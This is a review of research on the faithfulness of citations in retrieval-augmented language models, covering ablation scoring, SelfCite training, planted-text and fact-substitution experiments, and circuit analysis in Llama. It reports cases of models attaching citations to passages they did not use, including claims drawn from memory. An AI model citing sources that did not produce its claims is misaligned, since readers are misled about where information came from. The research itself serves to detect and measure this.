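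The researchers also intervened on the components they had found. Masking the top ten heads shifted the output by an average JSD score of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads, but 2.23 was within the spread for the random heads (±0.76). The result was clearer when they scaled down the top five heads and MLPs by up to 30%, and only when these were not helping the answer. This reduced hallucinations in a 7-billion-parameter model from 13.4% to 8.2%, compared with 12.7% when they did the same to five random ones. This is some evidence that the high-scoring components affect how the model uses its documents.

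The methods differ in what they remove and in how much access they need:

| Method | Removed from the prompt | Measured | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProvenAI | one document | wording and citations of a new answer | text only |
| Leave-one-out | one document or sentence | probability of the original answer | token probabilities |
| ContextCite | random subsets of sentences | probability of the original answer | token probabilities |
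| ARC-JSD, for sentences | one sentence | next-token distributions | full distributions |
| ARC-JSD, for components | the top-scoring sentence | output of each head and MLP | activations |
| MIRAGE | all documents, in its first step | next-token distributions, then gradients | weights |

Using a model's internals does not necessarily make a score more accurate. Liaw and colleagues note that gradients, which predict the effect of a tiny change to a word, can underestimate the effect of deleting it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes tests in which two documents gave different answers and the model chose one. Attention weights and integrated gradients, a refinement of the ordinary gradient, often failed to rank the chosen document's words above the other document's. Another method, MechLight, consistently ranked the chosen document's words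 higher.

### When two documents contain the same fact

Every method based on removal has trouble with repetition. Take an invented case in which documents A and B both state the answer:

| Documents in the prompt | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.94 |
| B only | 0.94 |
| neither | 0.30 |

Leave-one-out gives A and B each a score of log(0.95 / 0.94), about 0.01, but removing both lowers the log-probability by 1.15. Each document scores low because the other can substitute for it, like the backup components that Heimersheim and Nanda describe inside models. Li and colleagues suggest that if every sentence has a JSD score below 0.02 bits, the system should report that it used no evidence from the documents, but that report would be false in a case like this one.

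ContextCite does better because some of its random subsets leave out both documents. The logits of the four probabilities are 2.94, 2.75, 2.75 and −0.85, and the best linear fit, ignoring the LASSO penalty, gives each document a weight of 1.90. A single document that raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.95 would get 3.79, so A and B each get half the credit. But the formula wrongly predicts that removing one of them would lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.87, when the real probability barely moves. Cohen-Wang and colleagues foresaw this failure and suggest setting aside a few subsets to check the fit.

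Shapley values, from game theory, also divide the credit. A document's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the documents could be added. A adds 0.64 to the probability if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, so its value is 0.325, and B's is the same. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.65. The number of subsets doubles with each extra document, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) needs little computation because it has a language model judge how well each source supports each key point, then divides the credit based on those judgments. It therefore measures how well the sources support the answer rather than how much they influenced it.

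Documents often repeat the same fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied long documents such as financial reports, where a sentence often repeats a number from a chart. For 19.5% of 154 test questions, an exact copy of a required fact appeared outside the passage that the benchmark marks as evidence. A small human review suggested that the true share was closer to a third.

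They then gave four models six-page extracts that contained such copies. When they masked only the marked passage, 76% to 94% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they masked every copy they knew of, only 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the answers, masking a single passage would have made it seem unnecessary even though the answer depended on the fact it contained. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect was large in all four. For the three models on which they made the full comparison, masking copies found by a program rather than by annotators closed 78% of the gap. ContextCite behaved much as in the invented example. The marked passage received about a third of its usual score when there were copies, and all the copies together received about as much as a single passage normally would.

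Yuan and colleagues draw a distinction that applies to all the methods in this section. Masking one passage tests whether the answer needs that passage, while masking every copy tests whether it needs the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used. In the invented example, a model that uses only A, and uses B only when A is missing, could produce the same four probabilities as a model that combines the two. Splitting credit equally between A and B is reasonable, for example if a search company wanted to pay its sources, but the split doesn't show how much the model used each passage.

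The model can also have memorized the information in the documents, and deleting them from the prompt doesn't remove that memory. If the probability with neither document were 0.94 instead of 0.30, removing both A and B would have almost no effect. Trinh and colleagues deliberately created this situation by fine-tuning models on part of a collection of cybersecurity texts. They compared the scores that ContextCite and three other methods gave to passages before and after fine-tuning. The rankings changed considerably, with an agreement of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. They also adapted the scores to guess whether a passage contained information from the fine-tuning texts or information that was new to the model. The best result was 52%, where chance is 50%.

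When a model has learned a fact and no longer needs a passage that states it, the passage has less influence on the answer, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe low scores in such cases as intended. Trinh and colleagues count the changed rankings as a failure, based on the questionable view that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whatever the model has learned. A more serious problem is that a low score doesn't distinguish a document the model ignored from one it used while holding the same fact in memory.

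Internal evidence might distinguish these cases. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that a model's internal representations carry a trace of whether a document was in its training data, even if its output looks the same either way. They add that the trace does not establish which source a particular answer came from.

### Training a model to cite what ablation picks out

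If removal reveals which sentences influenced an answer, it can also serve as a training signal for citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a model for citing sentences that are both necessary and sufficient for the statement it has written. For a statement *r*, a set of cited sentences *E* and the full text *C*, the two parts of the reward are:

*necessity = log P(r | C) − log P(r | C without E)*

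*sufficiency = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C)*

Necessity is high if the statement becomes much less probable without the cited sentences. Sufficiency is high if the statement stays probable when the cited sentences are all that remains. Adding them cancels the term they share:

*reward = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)*

Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to cite. The model sampled up to ten sets of citations for each statement, and they kept the set with the highest reward. This raised its average citation F1 on the LongBench-Cite benchmark from 73.8 to 77.5. They then used about 2,000 pairs of documents and questions to train the model to prefer the selected citations to its original ones. The trained model scored 77.9 without extra sampling and 79.1 with it. ContextCite scored 68.9 on the same benchmark with 256 subsets, though with a different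 model.

The selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so the model could have learned from training to cite more instead of citing better. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues padded the shorter originals with random nearby sentences so that length no longer distinguished the two. F1 on one of the datasets was 71.5 with the padding. Without it, F1 was 60.5, lower than before training.

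They describe the result as teaching the model to identify for itself the sources that cause its statements. The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-4o graded the citations on the benchmark by whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The gain from 73.8 to 79.1 therefore shows only that the cited sentences supported the statements better. Sentences that make a statement more probable usually support it too, so a model could earn a higher reward by getting better at matching statements with similar text, without any information about what had led it to write those statements.

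A model that always earned the highest possible reward would still have the limitations of ablation. In the invented example, citing A alone earns log(0.94 / 0.94) = 0, and citing both A and B earns log(0.95 / 0.30) ≈ 1.15. SelfCite would therefore teach the model to cite both copies, including one that it may never have used, though a reader who wants to check the claim might welcome the second citation. If the model already knows the fact, the reward is close to zero for both the right document and an irrelevant one, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Trinh and colleagues name SelfCite as a system with this problem.

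SelfCite's citations are thus likely to agree better with ablation scores, and they are more often correct. Whether they are more faithful depends on how well ablation scores identify the real origin of a statement. Testing that requires cases where researchers already know the origin.

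## Experiments that plant or alter text in the documents

To test whether a statement really came from the document the model cites, researchers can edit the documents in the prompt and run the model again. Some copy words from the model's answer into a document that does not support it, then check whether the model cites that document instead. Others replace a fact throughout the documents and check whether the answer changes.

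### Planting words from the answer

In 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it questions from Natural Questions with five Wikipedia passages each. After the model had answered, they took a short statement that it had cited, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document. Then they asked the question again. Adding those words does not make the document evidence for the claim, so they took a citation to it as a sign of post-rationalisation.

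The model cited the edited document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for another part of its answer. The old statement reappeared in the new answer only 63% to 70% of the time. The citation percentages seem to cover just the cases where it reappeared, since 936 is 70% of the 1,344 questions with a random document.

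The test relies on Wallat and colleagues' proposal that adding irrelevant text should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They acknowledge that this assumes the added text does not change the model's internal process, which they did not check.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence and added them to the end of another passage.

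In one case the question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4 was a plot summary of "Christmas with the Joker", an episode of a Batman cartoon, and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4 and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

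### Subtracting the citations that would have happened anyway

A citation to an edited passage means little if the model would have cited that passage without the edit. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control:

*attributable rate = share of claims citing the passage with planted words − share citing it without them*

For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the second term is zero. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model always chose the most probable token, so it would write its original answer again. These were the results for the Qwen model:

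| Dataset | Citations that moved | Attributable rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages, and their combined rate is about one in eight, slightly below the "one in seven" that Khan and Bhuyan give. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference explains its low rate.

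The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages because the model cited them, so the citation rate without planted words was 100%. After planting, the model cited the edited passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, but this high rate reflected how they chose the cases rather than widespread post-rationalisation. When they counted only citations on the sentence that the words came from, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%, with as few as 61 cases on one dataset.

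This problem doesn't necessarily affect the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for similar documents, because they looked for citations attached to the copied statement. Khan and Bhuyan have a separate objection to counting only the answers in which the statement reappears. With nothing planted, the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers because the model tended to write the same thing twice.

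### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers improves its citations. They compared the Qwen model with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, with rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was correct. On Natural Questions, the agents' attributable rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, and the original model's was 14.0%.

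None of the agents improved significantly on any dataset. The only significant change was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse than the original model (5.9% against 2.9%, where lower is better). The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so smaller improvements could have gone unnoticed. An improvement of that size was impossible on RAGTruth because the original model was already at 2.9%.

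One would expect this result from a reward that ignores citations, but it may not hold for agents that choose their own documents. Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair but put the agents in a situation they had not trained for, and Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model.

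They suggest penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. This might work, but the model could also learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage without getting better at reporting where its answers came from.

### Why 57% and 14% are hard to compare

Both figures come from Natural Questions and from relevant documents that the model had not cited. The tests differ in too many ways to conclude from them that Command R+ post-rationalises four times as often as Qwen.

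Command R+ can attach several citations to one statement, so it can cite both the edited document and the original, which Wallat and colleagues would count as post-rationalisation. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so it had to drop its original citation to cite the edited document. Command R+'s prompt also had it predict which documents were relevant and which to cite, write an answer without citations, and then rewrite it with them. This is fairly close to adding citations afterwards, whereas Qwen's prompt had it write each citation along with its sentence.

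The denominators also differ. Wallat and colleagues excluded answers in which the old statement did not reappear. If they had counted these as cases where the citation did not move, the 57% would have been roughly 36% to 40%.

The two studies' results are close for random documents, at 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen, so the large gap is specific to relevant documents. One possible reason is that Command R+ had already marked some of the relevant documents as worth citing before it wrote its answer, but neither study tested this.

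### Whether a moved citation was unfaithful to begin with

If Qwen got Heath Ledger's name from passage 1 and then chose its citation by looking for a passage containing the words it had just written, it would correctly cite passage 1 in the original run. After the text was planted, it would find two matches and pick the wrong one. The first citation would still be faithful by the definition of Wallat and colleagues, because passage 1 supported the answer and influenced it. The moved citation would show only that the model chose its citations by an unreliable method.

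The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model could answer every question from memory and then attach the passage with the best evidence. It would never cite the planted fragments, so it would pass the test even though none of its citations were faithful. The 14% measures how often a few matching words are enough to make the model cite a passage, so the share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

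Khan and Bhuyan raise another objection to their own experiment. The edited passage does contain the planted words, and the prompt tells the model to use only the passages, so a model that cites the edited passage could be following that instruction. In their example, an edited passage about the Joker ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which a generous reader might take for a garbled statement of the answer. They did not check by hand how many cases were like this. For 37% of their Natural Questions items, all five passages came from the same article, so some citations may have moved only to a neighbouring passage. Neither objection has much force for passages borrowed from unrelated questions, which still received 10.8% of citations on this dataset.

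Citations can also change because of randomness in generation or the way a page is formatted. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved web searches by GPT-5.4 and selected pairs of pages that supported the same fact. When they regenerated 120 answers from identical prompts, the model changed its decision on whether to cite a given page in 15% of them. Khan and Bhuyan avoided this randomness by always taking the most probable token. Selvam and Ghosh also rewrote one page of each pair either as prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received an average of half a citation more per answer.

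The order of the documents can also affect which ones a model cites. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it was the first of eight and in 43% when it was the last, while order made no difference for Gemini. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran 252,000 trials with two documents each and found that relevance and order had the largest effect on which document a model cited first, while formatting had little effect. In Selvam and Ghosh's main experiment, however, moving a page above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 points, and in a second experiment it had no effect.

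When two pages support the same fact, citing either is correct, so switching from one to the other is not an error. These experiments show how much a citation can depend on presentation, but not which page the model used.

### Replacing a fact throughout the documents

Planted words test how a model chooses its citations. To test where the answer itself comes from, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed the facts in the documents:

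1. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the new answer gives the false number, label the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives the original number, label it as coming from memory.

They discarded cases where the number also appeared in the question, and most cases where the new answer gave neither number or both.

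In one test, researchers changed a date in passages about the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037, and it cited two of the edited passages. In another test, the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model answered "June 29, 1967". This date is clearly wrong, but the citations correctly identify the source of the year.

Abbas and colleagues used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with five passages each. They ran five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model:

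| Model | Claims from memory | Of these, with a citation | Claims from passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

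The four models above 1.5 billion parameters cited passages for claims from memory about as often as for claims from the passages, so a reader can't tell from a citation which source a claim came from. In the experiment, a reader who checked the cited passage would find a different number from the one in the claim, but in ordinary use the two would usually match.

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more, though most of the evidence comes from comparing the two smallest models with the largest. The model family mattered at least as much, since Llama-3.1-8B relied on memory at almost twice the rate of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B.

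### How far the rate depends on the edit

The figures in the table come from moving years by 18 to 40. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues moved years by 2 to 5, 8.2% when they moved them by 18 to 40, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200. The corresponding rates for Qwen2.5-14B were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. It is reasonable for a model to reject a date that is off by two centuries, and Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to implausible evidence. They consider the smallest changes closest to a test of where an answer comes from.

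Qwen2.5-7B's rate also rose when the prompt included example answers, from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

Even a plausible false date creates a conflict that was not there originally. A model that falls back on memory after the edit may still have used the passages before the edit, as in the Berlin example. A model that follows the false date might have answered from memory if nobody had changed the passage. The labels therefore reliably describe what the model does in a conflict, but they only suggest where its original answer came from.

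How models handle such conflicts depends heavily on the setup. Jeripity Venkata (2026, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*) put a single false sentence before a factual question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had given their own answer earlier in the conversation, these figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. When prompted to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the models followed the false sentence 7.6% and 6.1% of the time. This experiment did not involve citations, but it gives some reason to doubt that the rise with size among the Qwen models continues in much larger ones.

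### Dates left in the titles

Abbas and colleagues at first edited the text of the passages but not the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might say 2029 in its text, so a model could still read the true year from the title. Their procedure then wrongly labelled the answer as coming from memory. They found the mistake when human judges in a blind check disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them because of the unedited titles.

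Editing the titles too and excluding numbers that appeared in the question lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On QAMPARI, whose questions each have many answers, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. Before the correction, the rates across models and datasets were all between 12% and 22%, and the researchers had taken this consistency for a real finding. Any experiment that replaces names or dates in documents could have the same flaw.

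After the correction, three people judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the labels. Their majority verdict agreed with 82.8% of the labels. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, they thought the answer came from memory, but the procedure had attributed it to the passages. In most of these, the model had reported the false number and objected to it.

### Models that notice the edit

Such objections were common in answers from Qwen2.5-14B, the largest Qwen model. When the edited passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, its answer gave that date with citations but added that the dates seemed unusually high and that the information might contain an error. In 140 of its records, about a quarter, the answer included the false number, the number from the model's memory and an objection to the source. This happened once with Qwen2.5-7B, five times with Llama and never with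 the smaller models.

Qwen2.5-14B still generated objections in 43 cases when the researchers moved years by only 2 to 5. Those shifts never produced an impossible date, so impossible future dates do not explain the objections.

Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, because they include the passages' number. Excluding them would have raised the rate for Qwen2.5-14B from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither label fits well, since the answers plainly draw on both sources and show the reader that they do, which is more useful than a citation alone. Such answers also complicate future experiments, because a model that detects possible tampering in its documents may not use them as it normally would.

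### Recovering the labels without editing anything

The substitution test needs a second answer and works only for claims with a suitable number in them. Abbas and colleagues therefore checked whether ten other methods could tell claims from memory apart from claims from the passages. They averaged each method's AUROC over the six models:

| What the method measures | Methods | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
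| Effect of all the passages on the disputed number | change in entropy, JSD | 0.79 for both |
| Effect of all the passages on the whole sentence | ConSens, sentence likelihood | 0.70, 0.67 |
| Effect of removing or isolating passages | sufficiency, leave-one-out (two versions), necessity | 0.67, about 0.61, 0.59 |
| Whether the passages support or favour the claim | NLI, TrustMargin | 0.51, 0.46 |

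They also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random subsets per claim, and it scored 0.507, no better than chance. They suggest this is because deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once. ContextCite was designed to measure a passage's influence, and the result suggests that influence is a poor guide to whether the model would follow its memory over a conflicting passage.

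Abbas and colleagues explain the failure of NLI by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. This argument is sound in ordinary use, where a passage that agrees with the model's memory passes any check of whether it supports the answer.

But it can't explain their result, because the NLI model was given the edited passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory had their number in the cited passage, while 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages did. Searching for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The NLI model nevertheless gave the claims from memory higher support scores on average, 0.329 against 0.214, and three other NLI models did little better. The experiment therefore shows that these models often fail to detect a wrong number. That is a serious weakness in a tool that researchers use to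 score citations. A better verifier could fix it, but the more basic problem would remain.

### Knowing a fact and using it

The best methods in the comparison look only at the token where the number appears. One of them measures entropy, the model's uncertainty about that token:

*H = −sum over tokens t of P(t) × log P(t)*

In one invented case, a model without any passages gives the correct year, "1037", a probability of 0.9 and one other year 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33. In another, it spreads its probability evenly over ten years, for an entropy of 2.30. If reading the passages raises the probability of the correct year to 0.99 in both cases, with 0.01 left for one alternative, the entropy falls to 0.06. That is a reduction of 0.27 in the first case and 2.24 in the second. A small reduction suggests that the model could already answer the question without the passages.

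For five of the six models, neither entropy nor the probability of the number was useful when measured only with the passages present, because the model is confident either way once it has them. The useful information is what the model would have predicted without the passages.

This is also the method's weakness, since a model that can recall a fact may still take it from the passage. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number for 220 claims. After the edit, it answered from memory for 29 of these (13.2%) and followed the false passage for the other 191. Among the 205 claims for which it could not produce the number, 6 (2.9%) had the label "memory". Answers from memory were thus more than four times as likely when the model could recall the number. Among the claims it could recall, AUROC fell to 0.651, compared with 0.776 overall.

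Abbas and colleagues tested only signals from the model's output probabilities, but its activations might contain more information. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes on cases where the model could get a name from only one source. Either the model knew the name and the researchers had removed it from the passage, or the model did not know the name and had to read it in the passage. The probes identified the source with F1 scores of up to 0.96 out of 1.

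The probes did worse in harder cases. On questions where the passage contradicted the model's memory, scores were 0.77 to 0.81. When an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer, a simple linear probe scored 0.72 and a small neural network 0.54, so the probes were probably responding partly to the mere presence of the answer in the prompt. When both the passage and the model's memory could supply the answer, as is usual for a citation, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that models prefer the passage in such cases, but they had no independent labels to check the probe against.

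### When a warning is worth showing

A search tool could use one of these detectors to warn readers that a cited claim may have come from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues worked out when this would help. Let *p* be the precision, the share of warnings that are right, and let *c* be the cost of missing a claim from memory divided by the cost of a false warning. Each correct warning saves *c* and each false one costs 1, so on average:

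*net benefit per warning = p × c − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *1/(1 + c)*. If both errors are equally bad, *c* is 1, so more than half the warnings must be right. The highest precision in their ASQA tests was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B. At that precision, 45 of every 100 warnings would be right and 55 wrong, for a net loss of 10.

A false warning may be the less serious error, because it only makes the reader check a sound citation. If failing to flag a claim made from memory is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.25, and the same 100 warnings have a net benefit of 3 × 45 − 55 = 80. With errors weighted this way, warnings reduced the weighted total of errors by 32.1% for Qwen2.5-14B. The reduction was at most 7.4% for the other five models, and zero for three of them.

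Precision is low largely because claims from memory are rare. At Qwen2.5-7B's rate, 82 of every 1,000 claims come from memory. A detector that catches half of these and wrongly flags a tenth of the other claims would produce 41 correct warnings and about 92 false ones, a precision of 31%. Such a detector is worth using if *c* is 3 but not if it is 2, and Abbas and colleagues did not measure how much a missed claim or a false warning harms a reader.

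## The internal components that produce a citation

Editing documents can show that a model's citations are unreliable, but not how the model comes to write one. Van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the attention heads and MLPs that make it open a square bracket after its answer instead of ending the sentence with a full stop.

### The paired prompts

The researchers started with PopQA, a set of short factual questions with one clear answer each. For every question, they produced one document containing the answer and one irrelevant document, and ran the model with each. In the Uganda example, the prompt ends with "The capital of Uganda is", so the model only has to supply the name and then either cite or stop. The irrelevant document has the same form, for instance "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", and its names take up as many tokens as those in the relevant document.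 Each later word therefore has the same position in both prompts, which lets the researchers copy an activation from one run into the same place in the other.

The patching covered only prompts with a single sentence template, and only cases where the model clearly favoured a citation when given the relevant document and a full stop when given the irrelevant one. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out cases where the model has no clear preference or cites incorrectly.

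The score for each patch is the share of the gap in logit difference between the two runs that the patch closes. The logit difference is the opening bracket's logit minus the full stop's. Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, with the relevant document, and −5 in the corrupted run, with the irrelevant one. If copying one attention head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference from −5 to −3, the score is (−3 + 5) / (3 + 5) = 0.25, so this head restores a quarter of the tendency to cite. The model still wouldn't cite, because at −3 the full stop is about 20 times as probable as the bracket.

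### From a matching name to a citation

Citation seems to start with a name that appears in both the document and the question. An MLP in the first layer matters at the word "Uganda" in the document, and information from there reaches the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both prompts, so any difference in the activations at "Uganda" in the question must come from the document. Patching that activation was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss interpret the activation as an internal flag that marks Uganda as mentioned in the document.

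The evidence for the flag is better than the evidence for the step before it. Where one document has "Uganda", the other has a different word, and a patch so early in the model mostly just replaces one word with the other. The model would be expected to stop citing the document after this change, because the document is no longer about Uganda.

Many heads and MLPs in the middle of the model, from about layer 10 to layer 20, contribute to citation. Corrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but copying in the clean output of a single component typically restored only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss compare this to a logical AND, in which several conditions must all hold, so breaking one prevents a citation but supplying one is not enough to produce it. They call the group of components an "attributional ensemble" because no single head determines whether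 the model cites.

Computation at the last token of the answer determines whether the model next writes a bracket, which opens a citation, or a full stop. An MLP in layer 16 and a head in layer 24, among others, raise the bracket's logit relative to the full stop's. The score measures only the difference between these two logits, so it often can't show whether a component promotes the bracket or suppresses the full stop. Patching identified the locations that matter but didn't trace the connections between them, so the sequence of stages is partly inferred.

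### Whether citing runs beside answering

Van Dort and Heuss found that the match between the mentions of Uganda in the question and the document influenced the decision to cite more than the model's representation at the answer token, "Kampala", which was not among the most decisive influences. They had expected that representation to be central, as it should be if the model cites the document because it took "Kampala" from it. They suggest that citing may be a separate process that runs in parallel to answering. The model could recall Kampala from memory, detect that the document and the question are both about Uganda, and add the citation marker, producing a correct but unfaithful citation.

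The hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment falls well short of establishing it. Llama must be able to produce many of these capitals from memory, so the word after "is" may often have been the same in both runs, such as "Kampala". In those cases, an early patch at that position would replace the word with itself and have no effect, however much the decision depends on it. The model also computes the name one position earlier, at "is", so information about where the name came from might be there instead.

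A faithful model would also have to match the entity. To read the capital of Uganda from a document, it must first detect whether the document is about Uganda. A more telling test would use a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital. If the model cited that document for "Kampala", the matching would be shallow. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they did not map the components that produce the answer, so they could not check how much these overlap with the ones that produce the citation.

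*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the two are connected. The researchers asked four open models whether an answer had come from the document or from the model's own memory, to which the models had to reply "context" or "knowledge". After a model had answered, but before asking about the source, the researchers edited the vectors it had stored while reading the earlier text. Removing or replacing the document's vectors never changed the reply. Replacing the vectors for the question and answer with those from a run with a different document always changed it, although the words of the question and answer stayed the same.

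The models therefore worked out the source from something left over from answering the question, not by rereading the document. In two of the models, Afendulev and colleagues also altered these vectors while the model was answering, along directions that separated runs with a supporting document from runs with an irrelevant one. This switched the source of 51% to 85% of answers, even though the prompt favoured the original source. Random changes of the same size switched at most 24%.

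So the state behind the source report also affects the answer, which counts against a complete separation between the two. However, the state might record only that a relevant document was available. In that case, a model would reply "context" even if it recalled "Paris" while a supporting document was available. The flag at "Uganda" could be the same kind of record, and Afendulev and colleagues say that their experiments do not settle whether the state reflects the document's availability or its use. Their models also answered a direct question, which may work differently from adding a citation.

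### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss next tried to correct the model's mistakes by multiplying the outputs of the components they had found by a factor. A factor above 1 strengthens a component, and a factor below 1 weakens it.

| Failure | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citations on PopQA | 1.2 | over 90% restored |
| Spurious citations on PopQA | 0.6 | 9 of 13 removed |
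| Wrong set of documents cited on HotpotQA | 1.2 | correct sets rose from 0.001 to 0.024 |

The first result is strong evidence that these components help cause citations, particularly because the answers hardly changed. The second result is based on 13 cases, and the 95% interval for the true rate is about 42% to 87%.

When van Dort and Heuss applied one factor to the whole of PopQA, strengthening the components produced more correct citations with relevant documents and slightly more spurious ones with irrelevant documents. Weakening them reduced both. The best compromise was a factor of 1.1. The components seem mainly to control how often the model cites, so neither of the earlier results means that the model became better at judging when to cite. Strengthening them is useful to a developer whose model cites too little, but it does not separate faithful citations from unfaithful ones.

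HotpotQA is a harder test because each question comes with several documents and answering it requires combining information from them. The model had to cite all the required documents and no others. Its success rate across 6,808 questions rose more than twentyfold, but it still failed on more than 97% of them. Some of these failures were formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" where the test expected a bracketed number, and some of the improvement may have come from better formatting. A comparison with randomly chosen components, like the one Li and colleagues ran for ARC-JSD, would help show how much of the gain depends on having found the right components.

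On the same questions, the share of answers containing the correct text rose from 0.55 to 0.64. If this reflects better reading of the documents, then the citation components that van Dort and Heuss found also help with answering, and citing and answering are less separate than the two researchers suggest.

These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the evidence for the components comes from one-sentence documents in a fixed template. A model trained to cite long web pages might produce citations quite differently. More importantly, the experiments measure when the model adds a citation marker. They have no independent label for whether "Kampala" came from the document or from memory, so they can't establish a rate of faithful citations even for this model.

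### Scores for reading and recalling

Activation patching of this kind needs matched pairs of prompts, which ordinary questions don't come with. A less demanding approach records the activations from a single run and estimates how much the model is reading from its documents and how much it is recalling. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) introduced two scores for this.

The external context score compares a new token with the parts of the documents that an attention head focuses on. It takes the 10% of document tokens with the highest attention weights and averages their final-layer vectors:

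*context score = cosine similarity (average vector of those tokens, vector of the new token)*

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The parametric knowledge score uses the logit lens to turn the residual stream into token probabilities just before and just after an MLP, and measures how far they move:

*knowledge score = JSD (prediction before the MLP, prediction after the MLP)*

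Sun and colleagues applied the scores to answers from Llama-2-7B in RAGTruth, where human annotators had marked statements that the documents contradict or do not support. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher average context scores in sound answers than in hallucinated ones. The MLPs in later layers had higher knowledge scores in the hallucinated answers. The researchers concluded that these errors occur when the model loses information it has read and adds too much from memory.

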